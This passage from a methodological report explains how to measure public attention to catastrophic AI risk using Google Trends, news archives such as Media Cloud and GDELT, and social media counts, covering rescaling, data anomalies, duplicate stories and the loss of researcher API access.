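| Peak of 2014–15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Peak of 2023 | 50 | 100 | 4 |
| Peak of 2026 | 1,250 | – | 100 |

In the window ending in 2025, the 2014–15 wave is visible at six times the quiet level. Once the window includes 2026, the wave's value is 0.48, which rounds to zero, so the chart appears to show that nobody searched for the subject before 2023, even though the underlying data are the same. Choosing a window that ends before the new peak removes zeros caused by rounding, but usually not those caused by Google's minimum volume.

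To see both waves on one scale, the analyst downloads overlapping windows and uses the overlap to convert one scale into the other. Suppose a window ending in August 2026 gives an index of 60 for one week in August, and a window starting in August gives 3 for the same week because it also contains the September peak. Multiplying the newer window's values by 60 / 3 = 20 puts the September peak, which is 100 in that window, at 2,000 on the older scale.

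The 2,000 figure is approximate because Google Trends rounds values to whole numbers. The 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 and the 60 anything from 59.5 to 60.5, so the September peak lies somewhere between 1,700 and 2,420. Using many weeks of overlap, and choosing weeks with high values in both windows, reduces this error.

The same arithmetic makes it possible to compare a rare term with a very popular one through a term in between. If *r*xy is the peak of term *x* divided by the peak of term *y*, then

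*r*xz = *r*xy × *r*yz

For example, if a rare term peaks at 20 beside a medium one at 100, and the medium one peaks at 20 beside a popular one at 100, the rare term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% as popular as the popular one. Allowing for rounding, the true figure is between 3.8% and 4.2%. Comparing the rare and popular terms directly would give 4, which could be anywhere from 3.5% to 4.5%.

West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, automated this with a set of anchor terms ranging from rarely to frequently searched. The method discards any comparison in which a term peaks below 10, because rounding errors multiply along the chain. West used it to put 200 Bavarian towns on one scale. Munich had about 2% of the popularity of the search "facebook", and the small town of Arnstorf had about 0.003%. In an ordinary comparison of five towns, Arnstorf's score had been zero throughout the year.

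An official interface for researchers and developers would make much of this work unnecessary. Google (2025) announced one on July 24, 2025, and promised a scale that stays the same across requests, so that users can join results directly. The data cover only the most recent 1,800 days, so in December 2026 they start around the beginning of 2022. The interface can therefore put the 2023 and 2026 waves on one scale, but not the 2014–15 wave. Data from spring 2023 will start to drop out in early 2028.

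Google describes the official Google Trends API as an alpha test, open to a limited group of developers who have to apply. *Explaining Google Trends* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the case in August 2026. Pytrends, a popular unofficial tool for downloading the data, was archived by its volunteer maintainers in April 2025. Most analysts are therefore left with the Google Trends website or ready-made collections such as OECD.AI's *Google Trends Data*, which covers AI topics in OECD and G20 countries since 2010 and is more useful for studying interest in AI generally than in catastrophic risk.

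### When Google changes its data collection

Even when windows are joined correctly, the data may not be comparable over time. Google changed how it collects or locates searches in 2011, 2016 and 2022, according to Djorno and colleagues. The 2016 and 2022 changes fall between the waves of 2014–15 and 2023.

The 2022 change is the best documented. In July 2022, Google told users of its health research service that it had switched to a more comprehensive sample, starting with data for January 1, 2022. Myburgh happened to download data just before and just after the switch. The two downloads agreed closely for earlier years, but for the first months of 2022 the typical correlation was only 0.26, and the new values were mostly higher. Myburgh concluded that researchers shouldn't treat an increase after January 2022 as evidence of more searching. The study had only one download from before the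 switch, and it didn't test the public website. Djorno and colleagues nevertheless apply the warning to Google Trends as a whole. It would be unwise to treat a modest increase between 2021 and 2023 as real without checking other terms.

Smaller changes can happen without notice. Djorno and colleagues saw the number of zeros in their flu-related data rise by 40% at the start of 2024. *Correcting the Signal*, by TickerTrends, a company that sells adjusted search data, describes unrelated terms, from consumer brands to new technologies, spiking at the same time and with the same shape in mid-October. No real event would increase searches for all of them at once.

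### The anomaly of summer 2025

On June 5, 2025, the Google Trends index showed an unexplained jump for "AI risk" and "AI safety," the terms that someone studying AI risk would try first. It stayed high through August 1, then dropped back to its earlier path of steady growth on August 2.

The rise in searches does not match the dates of a European Commission consultation that was offered as an explanation. The consultation was about the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and people invited to respond might have searched for the subject. It opened on June 6, a day after the jump, and closed six weeks later, about two weeks before the drop. As a targeted consultation, it also would have involved few people. The Act's obligations for makers of general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, but that should have increased searches rather than ended the rise.

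Random noise is an even worse explanation, since it wouldn't push two terms in the same direction for 58 days. Google could have changed its sampling or filtering, as it had before. Automated searches are another possibility. Google says it filters out the vast majority of irregular activity but occasionally leaves some in so that those responsible don't learn they were detected. Companies do run searches in bulk. OpenAI used a firm called SerpApi to extract Google results for ChatGPT's answers about current events, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT’s answers came from Google Search after all*. Google sued SerpApi that December (DeLaine Prado, 2025, *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*). Nothing links SerpApi to the anomaly, but an automated search program switched on in June and off in August would produce this kind of shape.

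Several checks would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Check | More people searching | Change in Google's data | Automated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries and languages | Rise is strongest where the event was news; translated terms rise too | Similar jump in many places | Often one country, or English only |
| Related queries | Name a person, event or law | Little change | Odd or repetitive wording |
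| Control terms of similar popularity | No jump | Jump on the same dates | No jump, unless the same program searched for them |
| Weekends | Usual dip or rise | Usual dip or rise | Weekly pattern weakens |
| News articles and Wikipedia visits | Rise as well | No change | Usually no change |

The control terms are the most useful of these. An analyst could chart ten phrases that are about as popular as "AI safety" but unrelated to AI, such as "fire safety training", for the same months. If several jumped on June 5 and fell on August 2, the cause would almost certainly lie in Google's data. If none did, related queries and news counts could help distinguish searches made by people from those made by programs.

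Nobody appears to have published such a test. The shape alone suggests an artifact, since real interest after a news event usually fades over days or weeks instead of stopping overnight. Until there is better evidence, anyone checking for a wave of interest in 2025 should leave out those 58 days or use different terms. Annual averages for these two phrases are also suspect, because the high period makes up almost a sixth of the year.

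### Are 2023 and 2026 still comparable?

Many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into Google. In November 2026, Adam Fry of OpenAI said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's volume and had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts only questions that lead ChatGPT to search the web. The count might therefore exclude a question such as "could AI wipe us out?", which the model can answer without searching.

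The loss of searches doesn't necessarily distort the index. Because Trends reports shares, the index stays the same if every kind of search moves to chatbots at the same rate. The distortion comes from differences. If a fraction *m* of the searches for a term has moved, and a fraction *M* of all searches, the term's share changes by a factor of

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *M*)

With *m* at 40% and *M* at 10%, this is 0.67, so constant curiosity about AI extinction would look like a one-third decline. Searches on this subject have probably moved to chatbots faster than average, because people interested in AI are more likely to use chatbots. These searches are also often questions that a chatbot can answer, while many other searches are just a way to reach a particular website.

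The best evidence on *M* is older than OpenAI's figure. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household started using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell by about 39% of their earlier average in weeks 20 to 30. But fewer than 8% of households visited ChatGPT in any month, so if those households searched about as much as others, total searches would have fallen by only about 3%. Households also chose when to start using ChatGPT, so something else that changed at the same time may have contributed to the fall.

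Shi and colleagues therefore also looked at February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Households already using ChatGPT without an account showed no detectable overall change in conventional searches, though those that had searched little before cut back by about 36%. ChatGPT use has grown a lot since then, and the study didn't cover phones, so *M* is probably well above 3% now.

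Automated searches can push the index in the opposite direction. Assertive Media's *Could query fan outs impact Google Trends demand data* reports that the index for "seo" (search engine optimization) rose almost vertically to a record in 2025 and 2026. The marketing agency suspects the cause is AI systems, which can split one question into many searches. The evidence is weak, because the agency didn't test other explanations and Google says it excludes searches made by its own AI products. Searches by other companies' programs could still be counted.

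Search levels from 2023 and 2026 are therefore comparable only when the difference is large. If half of all searches about AI extinction had moved to chatbots while Google's total stayed the same, the index would understate interest by a factor of two. A fall of a third in the index between 2023 and 2026 would then be poor evidence that interest had fallen. A move to chatbots couldn't produce a tenfold increase, but automated searches might, so an analyst would still need control terms. Comparisons within a few weeks, such as August with September 2026, are much safer because people's habits change little in that time.

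### What a search reveals about worry

Search figures don't record why people searched, and Google cautions that Trends "is not a scientific poll". Media coverage can also prompt searches directly, so a rise after a front-page story may show only that people wanted to read the story.

One advantage of searches over polls is that nobody has to admit a fear to an interviewer. A sudden increase in searches for "will AI kill us" would be better evidence of worry than an increase in searches for "AI safety", which attracts students and job seekers. But even searches that seem unambiguous can be weakly linked to people's state of mind. *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* found that searches for terms such as "suicide methods" were a poor guide to the number of suicides.

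A fall in searches doesn't show that people are less worried. People who first hear about AI extinction may look it up that evening, stay worried for years and never search for it again. Google Trends would then show only a brief spike, even though surveys could find a lasting rise in concern.

Few studies have compared AI searches with surveys. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) combined US search data for 20 AI-related terms into one index and compared it with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but only three survey dates were available. With three points, unrelated series would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time. Because Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, even a perfect match would support using searches to measure attention, but not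 concern.

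## Counting news coverage with Media Cloud, GDELT and press archives

People often search for a subject because they have just seen it in the news, so it helps to know what journalists were publishing when searches rose. Researchers count news stories mainly with two free databases, Media Cloud and GDELT, and with Nexis, ProQuest and Factiva, which universities and companies pay to search. A nonprofit group and two American universities maintain Media Cloud. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, covers online and television news from around the world. All these sources cover different outlets, and none covers everything, so the same search can produce different counts.

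### Media Cloud

*Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the archive works. Media Cloud keeps a directory of news sites and regularly checks each site's RSS feed (a machine-readable list of new articles) or the similar list that publishers prepare for Google News. It downloads each new article, extracts the headline, date, language and text, and adds them to a searchable index, usually within about a day. In December 2025 the index held more than 1.8 billion stories and was growing by almost 400,000 a day. The total has since passed 2 billion, according to Northeastern University's *Media Cloud*.

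To search Media Cloud, a researcher picks outlets or a ready-made collection of them, sets the dates and enters search terms joined by AND and OR. Media Cloud returns the number of matching stories per day and their share of the chosen outlets' stories. Because of copyright, users can download the URLs of matching stories but not their text, so anyone who wants to read or classify the articles has to get them from the publishers.

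Media Cloud began in 2008, but it has data for an outlet only from the day its software started reading that outlet's feed. A search of 2014 therefore covers fewer outlets than a search of 2023. Bermejo and colleagues report that the volume of stories rose quickly when the project added large batches of sites in 2013 and 2017, and has declined since 2022. They don't know why it declined, but they suspect that publishers are blocking automated collection because of AI companies, or that fewer sites now offer RSS feeds. Either way, a raw count will probably understate how much coverage grew between 2023 and 2026.

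Older results may also be hard to reproduce. The team switched off its previous system in December 2023 and finished reprocessing the whole archive in September 2025, so the same query can now return a different number than it did in 2022.

### GDELT

GDELT machine-translates online news from 65 languages into English, so one English query searches all of them. This helps with worldwide counts, but a query can only match the translated wording. If the software translates a phrase as "danger to our existence", a search for "existential risk" will miss it.

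According to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*, which documents the text search, the standard measure of coverage is the share of all articles GDELT monitors that match the query. GDELT uses a share because the number of articles published worldwide varies so much with the time of day, weekends and holidays. The denominator stays global even if the query is restricted to one country, so a search of American outlets gives American matches as a share of the world's news. To get their share of American news, the analyst has to use the raw-count mode twice, once with the search terms and the country filter and once with only the filter, and divide the first count by the second.

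Two of GDELT's search operators are useful for finding coverage of catastrophic AI risk. One requires words to appear near each other, such as "AI" within 20 words of "extinction". The other requires a word to appear several times, which removes many articles that mention it only in passing. GDELT also has a smoothing option that averages over up to 30 time steps, but it moves peaks later by days or even weeks, which makes it unsuitable for dating a wave of coverage.

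GDELT's documentation lists search coverage back to January 2017 but also requires start dates within the last three months. An analyst should first test how far back the search reaches by looking for an old event with a known date. For longer histories, researchers download the Global Knowledge Graph, a set of files that record the people, places, themes and emotional tone GDELT's software found in each article. Those files don't include the text, so searching for a new phrase requires downloading the articles themselves.

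GDELT's most serious recent failure came in 2025. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) found that the Global Knowledge Graph was missing 1,665 consecutive 15-minute batches, from the evening of June 14 to the early hours of July 2. The likely cause was a Google Cloud breakdown on June 12. The gap of about 17 days falls inside the 58 days when Google Trends showed unexplained interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety", so the Global Knowledge Graph files can't show whether news coverage rose throughout that period.

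Klimin rebuilt part of the missing record from web archives. The rebuilt set contains 281,620 articles, about 14% of the number GDELT would normally have collected, and its mix of themes differs from GDELT's. Klimin warns against using it for complete counts, so it is better to leave the gap empty when counting AI stories.

Even when GDELT is working normally, it covers only one of many possible selections of outlets. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, compared the two free collections for the first half of 2023. Each held roughly 100 million articles, but only 4,626 sites appeared in both, out of 63,325 in GDELT and 27,032 in Common Crawl News. The true overlap may be larger, because the paper's list of the biggest sites includes the "www." prefix for Common Crawl News but not for GDELT. If the comparison did the same, it would have counted some sites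 as two. Even with perfect overlap, GDELT would have more than 36,000 sites that Common Crawl News lacked.

GDELT also contains duplicates and misclassified articles, according to Bermejo and colleagues. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* used GDELT to study protests in six European countries. To make the data usable, the researchers had to collect additional data, translate articles, train classifiers and code material by hand.

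### Television

GDELT's television search uses recordings from the Internet Archive. The GDELT Project explains that it divides each broadcast into 15-second clips and searches their closed captions, and that it covers about 150 stations, with some recordings from as early as 2009. All the search words must occur in the same clip. People speak about 40 words in 15 seconds, so the search may miss a segment in which a presenter mentions AI and gets to human extinction three sentences later. An optional setting also searches the 15 seconds before and after each clip.

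An earlier version of GDELT's Television Explorer counted caption sentences. GDELT switched to measuring airtime partly because average sentence length differs between stations, according to the GDELT Project's *The New Television Explorer Launches*.

A count can be zero even when people on air discussed the subject. The GDELT Project's *New Television News Completion File* describes a daily list of which half-hours of each station the archive has processed, but a half-hour can be marked "done" even if the program had no captions. The GDELT Project's *Television News Visual Explorer* reports that GDELT has separately produced machine transcripts of 5.15 million uncaptioned broadcasts from 237 channels, going back to 2001. Analysts who add these to captioned broadcasts should check that any increase in the count doesn't come from the extra text. Some shows also reach the archive late, so counts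 for the latest few days may be too low.

### Nexis, ProQuest and Factiva

Commercial archives are the best option for newspapers from before the web, and often for those behind paywalls. Bermejo and colleagues note that LexisNexis, the company behind Nexis, has thousands of sources and reaches further back than Media Cloud, but limits how many results users can retrieve. Coverage depends on which publications the company has licensed and what each researcher's library has bought, so two researchers who both report searching Nexis may have searched different newspapers.

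Press archives can have large gaps. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used a LexisNexis collection that lacked both the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43% of the articles that mentioned AI, while the *New York Times* supplied 3%. Counts meant to measure journalism should exclude such services.

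ProQuest records also include subject headings, so a researcher can count articles whose main subjects include AI instead of every article that mentions it. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used these headings to count AI articles in three American newspapers. This method counts fewer passing mentions, but comparisons between years depend on ProQuest applying the headings consistently.

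| | Media Cloud | GDELT, online news | GDELT, television | Nexis, ProQuest, Factiva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of collection | Reads publishers' lists of new articles | Monitors news sites worldwide | Searches Internet Archive recordings | Licenses content from publishers |
| Earliest material | 2008; later for most outlets | January 2017 or the last three months; the documentation gives both | 2009 for captions | Decades ago for many newspapers |
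| Searchable text | Full text in about 20 languages | English translations from 65 languages | Captions | Usually full text, headlines and subject headings |
| Volume share | Yes, for the chosen outlets | Yes, but of all monitored news | Yes, as airtime | Usually requires a second search for the total |
| Article text | No | No | Short clips and captions | Often, within license limits |

### One count from start to finish

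Suppose an analyst uses Media Cloud to find out whether American news sites covered catastrophic AI risk more in September 2026 than in August.

1. **Fix the outlet list.** Start with a collection of American outlets and download the list. Keep only outlets that supplied stories in every week of both months, and save the final list with the results, because Media Cloud's staff continue to edit their collections.
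2. **Run the query.** Use one list of terms for both months, with brackets, such as ("artificial intelligence" OR AI) AND ("human extinction" OR "end humanity" OR superintelligence). A real list would be longer, and the analyst would test its precision and recall on a hand-labeled sample. Record the date of the search as well, since late stories can still enter the archive.
3. **Remove duplicates,** if the question calls for it. Download the matching stories, group the copies and keep the earliest in each group.
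4. **Divide by all stories** from the same outlets. If the numerator excludes copies, the denominator should too. Suppose that 300 of 20,000 stories match, and that removing copies leaves 150 of 14,000. The share is 1.5% with copies and about 1.1% without. Dividing 150 by 20,000 gives 0.75%, which answers neither question.
5. **Check for days when collection failed.** Compare each day's total with the usual total for that weekday, first for the whole list and then for each large outlet.

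To remove copies from the denominator, a researcher has to download the list of all stories, not just the matching ones. This is usually feasible, since two months at 20,000 stories a day come to about 1.2 million stories, and Media Cloud's standard limit allows about 4 million a week.

The last step is easy to skip because a failure often doesn't show in the share. In these invented figures, collection broke down for most of Wednesday:

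| Day | Matching stories | All stories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 120 | 20,000 | 0.60% |
| Tuesday | 130 | 20,000 | 0.65% |
| Wednesday | 26 | 4,000 | 0.65% |
| Thursday | 140 | 20,000 | 0.70% |

The raw count falls by 80% on Wednesday, but the share doesn't change. The share is still reliable if the missing 16,000 stories were a random selection. If they came mainly from national newspapers, which may cover AI more than local stations do, Wednesday's share is too low, and the analyst should treat the day as missing. Entering it as zero would be worse, because it would lower the month's average.

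### One CNN story on three websites

On September 28, 2026, CNN released a story by Brittany Shammas about parents who worry that AI could end humanity before their children grow up. The same story appeared on the websites of the local television stations KESQ in Palm Springs, California; KTVZ in Bend, Oregon; and KEYT in Santa Barbara, California. Media Cloud identifies each story by its web address, so it would count these as three stories if it collected all of them.

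Three is the right count for measuring reach, or how many people could have come across the story, because the stations serve different towns and someone in Bend is unlikely to read the Palm Springs site. But the count is a crude measure, since CNN's own page probably had more readers than the three local copies together. Audience figures for each site are a better guide where they exist.

If the question is how often journalists chose to cover the subject, the three copies should count as one, because CNN's editors made that choice. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), the copy on KESQ's site, gives little sign that the station made its own decision to republish the story. It names "CNN Newsource", CNN's service for local stations, as the author, and its timestamp is 29 seconds past 2 a.m. in Palm Springs, so software probably posted it. The three stations also have the same owner,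 News-Press & Gazette Company, and even a deliberate decision to carry CNN's stories may have been made once for all three.

The choice to count copies can change a trend. If CNN signed up 50 more stations next year, a count of copies would rise without any extra reporting. The increase would reflect a larger potential audience rather than more interest in AI risk among editors.

Finding copies takes more than comparing headlines, because local sites sometimes rewrite them. A common method breaks each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures how many runs two articles share:

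*J* = (runs in both articles) / (runs in either article)

An 800-word article has 796 such runs. If a station changes one word in the middle, five runs change, and *J* is 791 / 801, or about 0.99. If the station instead cuts the last 200 words, *J* drops to 596 / 796, or about 0.75. A cutoff of 0.9 would treat the shortened version as a new story, so the analyst should try several cutoffs and read some of the pairs that score near each one. Computing *J* requires the articles' text. An analyst who has only Media Cloud's data can match headlines and dates, then check doubtful cases by hand.

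Duplicates are common enough to distort counts of news coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, retrieved 15,539 articles from 18 news sites and discarded 4,827 (31%) as complete or near-complete copies. Some were duplicates only because the researchers searched each site with three overlapping terms. Others were republished articles, including those on MSN, which carries other outlets' news.

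### Outlet lists, paywalls, headlines and languages

The measured share of stories about AI risk can change when an outlet drops out of the data, even if every outlet covers the subject exactly as before. If a technology site devotes 10% of its stories to AI risk, a local newspaper devotes 1%, and each publishes 1,000 stories a month, their combined share is 5.5%. If the technology site then blocks Media Cloud's software, the measured share falls to 1%. A fixed list of outlets only helps if the analyst also removes an outlet from the whole series when its data stop partway through.

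Paywalls can cause a similar error that is harder to notice. When a newspaper adds a paywall, collection software may still record every story but capture only the first few sentences. Articles that first mention extinction in the tenth paragraph then disappear from the results, while the total number of articles stays the same. One check is to chart a word unrelated to AI that tends to appear late in articles, such as "spokesperson". If its count also drops at that outlet on the same day, the software has probably lost part of the text.

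Some researchers leave out newspapers with paywalls. Ryazanov and colleagues did so, arguing that most people get their news from free sites. That is reasonable for a study of what the public reads, but it excludes the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which influence other journalists.

Analysts also have to decide whether to search headlines or full text. Headline searches find fewer passing mentions but miss many relevant articles. For example, a headline search for "extinction" would miss the CNN story "Parents confront a new fear: Could AI end humanity before their kids grow up?", but a full-text search would find the word in the opening paragraph. Full-text searches can match too much, especially when the software captures menus and links to other stories along with the article. In the sample Ryazanov and colleagues collected, 4,525 articles mentioned AI elsewhere on the page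 but not in the body. One link to an alarming story, repeated across a site, could create hundreds of false matches in a day.

Most of these counts also lean toward English. About 44% of Media Cloud's stories are in English, as were 36% of GDELT's in the first half of 2023. Media Cloud doesn't properly support searches in Chinese or Japanese, although those languages make up about 7% of its stories. In a worldwide count, these stories add to the total but almost never to the matches.

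Studies that cover several countries can still draw mostly on American articles. In the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, 64.5% of the articles came from the United States, and the Indian articles came from only four websites. Their 27-country study found that existential risk made up a larger share of AI-risk coverage in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%), but it included only English-language articles, which most Europeans don't read. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes one of the few studies to include other languages. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. Such fears therefore also appeared outside the English-language press, but the finding doesn't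 show how much of the coverage they made up.

### What the counting studies found

Most published counts measure coverage of AI in general. One of the best known is by Nguyen and Hekman, who analyzed 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They also used a word list to find mentions of four risks, none of them specifically about catastrophe: biased data, surveillance, disinformation and cyberattacks.

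| Study | Articles | Outlets and period | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | 125,567 that mention AI | 285 US sources, 2012–2020 | AI in general, and four common ways of presenting it |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 | Four US and UK outlets, 2010 to May 2021 | AI in general, and four data risks |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | 18 free news sites, May 2022 to May 2023 | AI in general, and the language of danger |
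| Vicsek and colleagues | Yearly totals, plus 208 read closely | Three US newspapers, 2010–2024 | AI in general, and its costs and benefits |

These studies disagree about when coverage peaked before the launch of ChatGPT. Nguyen and Hekman found a peak in 2018, and Vicsek and colleagues found one in 2019. The CSET data suggest a later peak. Imbrie and colleagues reported that 728 articles in 2020, or 1.3% of that year's AI articles, described AI as a race or contest. This implies a total of about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, close to half of all those they found in nine years.

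The most likely explanation is the mix of sources. CSET's collection was full of press releases, and Imbrie and colleagues didn't adjust for changes in the available sources. Some outlets in their analysis appeared only in 2020. Companies may well have been issuing more announcements about AI while major newspapers were losing interest in it.

News coverage clearly surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the release with the six months after. Their abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but in their results the average went from 132 articles a month to 842, which is 6.4 times as many. The lower figure is the better one to use because it fits the size of their sample. Even it may be somewhat high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages. Vicsek and colleagues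 also found a sharp increase in 2023, in three newspapers that weren't in the other sample.

It is harder to measure whether coverage also became more worried. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or an attack. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Those labels also cover sentences in which AI protects people, so two coders read 400 of the sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it, and the other's figures were similar. The tone therefore probably changed more than the label counts alone suggest. Much of the change came from stories about particular abuses such as fraud, but vague warnings about AI roughly doubled as a share of the danger-related sentences.

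Catastrophic risk is a small part of AI news coverage. Vicsek and colleagues closely read 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. CSET's nearest category was "Killer Robots", which combined autonomous weapons with phrases such as "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". The category's share of AI articles peaked in 2015 and had fallen to 0.2% by 2020. But the 96 articles found in 2020 were well above the nine-year average of 53, so journalists were still writing about the subject while other AI news grew much faster.

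The CSET search also missed many relevant articles. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 AI articles that it hadn't assigned to any of their four categories and found that six belonged in one. At that 2.4% error rate, the search missed roughly 2,900 of about 122,000 such articles, almost as many as the 3,207 it found. Recall was therefore about 50%, but with so few errors in the sample, it could have been anywhere from a third to three-quarters. Nobody tested whether recall stayed the same from year to year.

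Ryazanov and colleagues also counted articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks as well as people). This is a loose proxy for coverage of catastrophic risk, since many such articles are optimistic. They found 15 before ChatGPT's release and 100 after, about 1.9% of AI articles in both periods. People who read only AI news were no more likely to come across the idea after the release, but everyone else was probably several times more likely to, because there was much more AI news.

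## Counting discussion on X, Reddit and forums

Posts on X, Reddit and specialist forums reflect public attention more closely than news counts do, because anyone with an account can post. But most users rarely post, and since 2023 the platforms have made it much harder for outsiders to count posts.

### Posts, authors, replies and views

Platforms offer several things to count:

| Count | What it says about attention | What can raise it without more people paying attention |
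|---|---|---|
| Posts | How much users write about the subject | A few people posting more often |
| Distinct authors | How many accounts cared enough to write | One person running many accounts |
| Replies | How much people argue about it | A long quarrel between two users |
| Likes and reposts | How many accounts reacted with a click | Organized campaigns and bots |
| Views | How often posts appeared on a screen | Repeat views, or a change in how the platform ranks posts |

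The best way to check whether more people are talking about AI extinction is usually to count distinct authors. Suppose 900 people write one post each in a week and five campaigners write 20 each, which makes 1,000 posts by 905 authors. The next week, the campaigners write 120 each and everyone else writes one again. Posts rise by 50% to 1,500, but there are still 905 authors. If 500 new people had written one post each instead, posts would have risen by the same 50% and authors by 55%.

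Author counts can't be added across periods, because someone who posts on Monday and Tuesday is one author for the week but appears in both daily counts. In a random sample of posts, the number of authors also depends on how often each person posts. If 1,000 people write one post each, a 10% sample contains about 100 of them. If the same people write five posts each, it contains about 410, because each person has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of appearing at least once. The number of authors seems to quadruple although it hasn't changed. Sampling accounts instead of posts avoids this problem.

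### What 169 million views means

View counts are the largest figures and lead to the worst misreadings. According to X's *About view counts*, someone who looks at a post on a computer and then on a phone adds two views, and authors who look at their own posts also add views.

The view count also leaves out people who aren't logged in and anyone who sees the post embedded in a news article. techyes' *Twitter view count roll out personal info* (2022) shows that Twitter's definition included embedded posts when it introduced public view counts in December 2022. Counts for posts from early 2023 and from 2026 may therefore follow different rules.

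Like PBS, the Associated Press reported views of Jacob Coxon's resignation posts as a number of people (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, reported that an essay on AI and jobs drew 55 million views in 24 hours, but the photo caption said that more than 50 million *people* had viewed it.

Outsiders can put only loose limits on the number of people who saw Coxon's post. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that it had 169 million views and 790,000 likes on September 13. An account can like a post only once, so between about 790,000 and 169 million accounts saw it. If the average account saw it three times, the number would be about 56 million. Adding the views of several posts increases the uncertainty because the same person may be counted for each post. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton,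 2026) put Evan Hubinger's post supporting Coxon at 41 million views, and many of those viewers had probably seen Coxon's post too.

Published figures for Coxon's post also differ because writers checked the counter at different times. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* gives the lowest figure. Two Axios stories, one of them *Scoop*, gave different totals for the same day. AInauten's *Jacob Coxon’s Anthropic Resignation Sparks AI Controversy Hits 133 Million Views* and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge each give a figure without an exact time.

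| Time of reading or publication | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 9, morning | 86 million | Harding |
| September 9 | Over 110 million | Axios |
| September 9 | Over 115 million | Axios, *Scoop* |
| Not given | 133 million | AInauten |
| Not given | 140 million | The Algorithmic Bridge |
| September 10, 4:24 p.m. Eastern | Over 150 million | Forlini |
| September 10, about 9 p.m. Eastern | 159 million | Newton |
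| September 13, morning | 169 million | paddo |

A view count is a running total, so it keeps rising after interest has faded. To measure attention at a given time, an analyst has to subtract one reading from the next and divide by the hours between them. Coxon's post gained at least 64 million views between Wednesday morning and Thursday afternoon, or about 2 million an hour, but only 10 million between Thursday evening and Sunday morning, or roughly 200,000 an hour. Attention to the post fell by about nine-tenths while its total views rose from 110 million to 169 million.

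Comparing posts requires view counts taken the same length of time after posting. Lichtenberg reports that Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 150 million in less time, about 150 times as many. Paddo's comparison with Jan Leike's 2024 post gives a factor of 28, but this probably understates the difference, because it uses five days of views for Coxon's post and a total for Leike's that may have built up over two years. The jobs essay that Kahn described came closer, with 55 million views after a day, compared with about 115 million for Coxon's post at the same age.

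Anyone tracking a post should save timestamped readings of its counts while it spreads. X's data service gives separate totals for paid and unpaid views only to the post's owner, and only for posts from the last 30 days. For Coxon's post, that period ended in early October.

### How researchers lost access

Until 2023, Twitter was the easiest large platform to study. Its free application programming interface (API) let software request data, and verified academics could get more data than other users. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the period that began around 2010 as a golden age for such research.

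Free access to X's data ended in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Mimizuka and colleagues give prices from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month for a million. At the higher tier, ten million posts would cost $50,000 and take ten months to download. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) gives a different entry price, $200 for 15,000 posts. The researchers lost free access while still collecting data.

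Reddit also began charging for API access in 2023, at $0.24 per 1,000 requests, though noncommercial users kept a free allowance. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit's data were valuable and that the company didn't need to give them to some of the world's largest companies for free, according to *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024).

Losing Pushshift, an independent archive of nearly everything on Reddit, hurt researchers more. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes a collection of 651 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 and later reopened the service only to its volunteer moderators.

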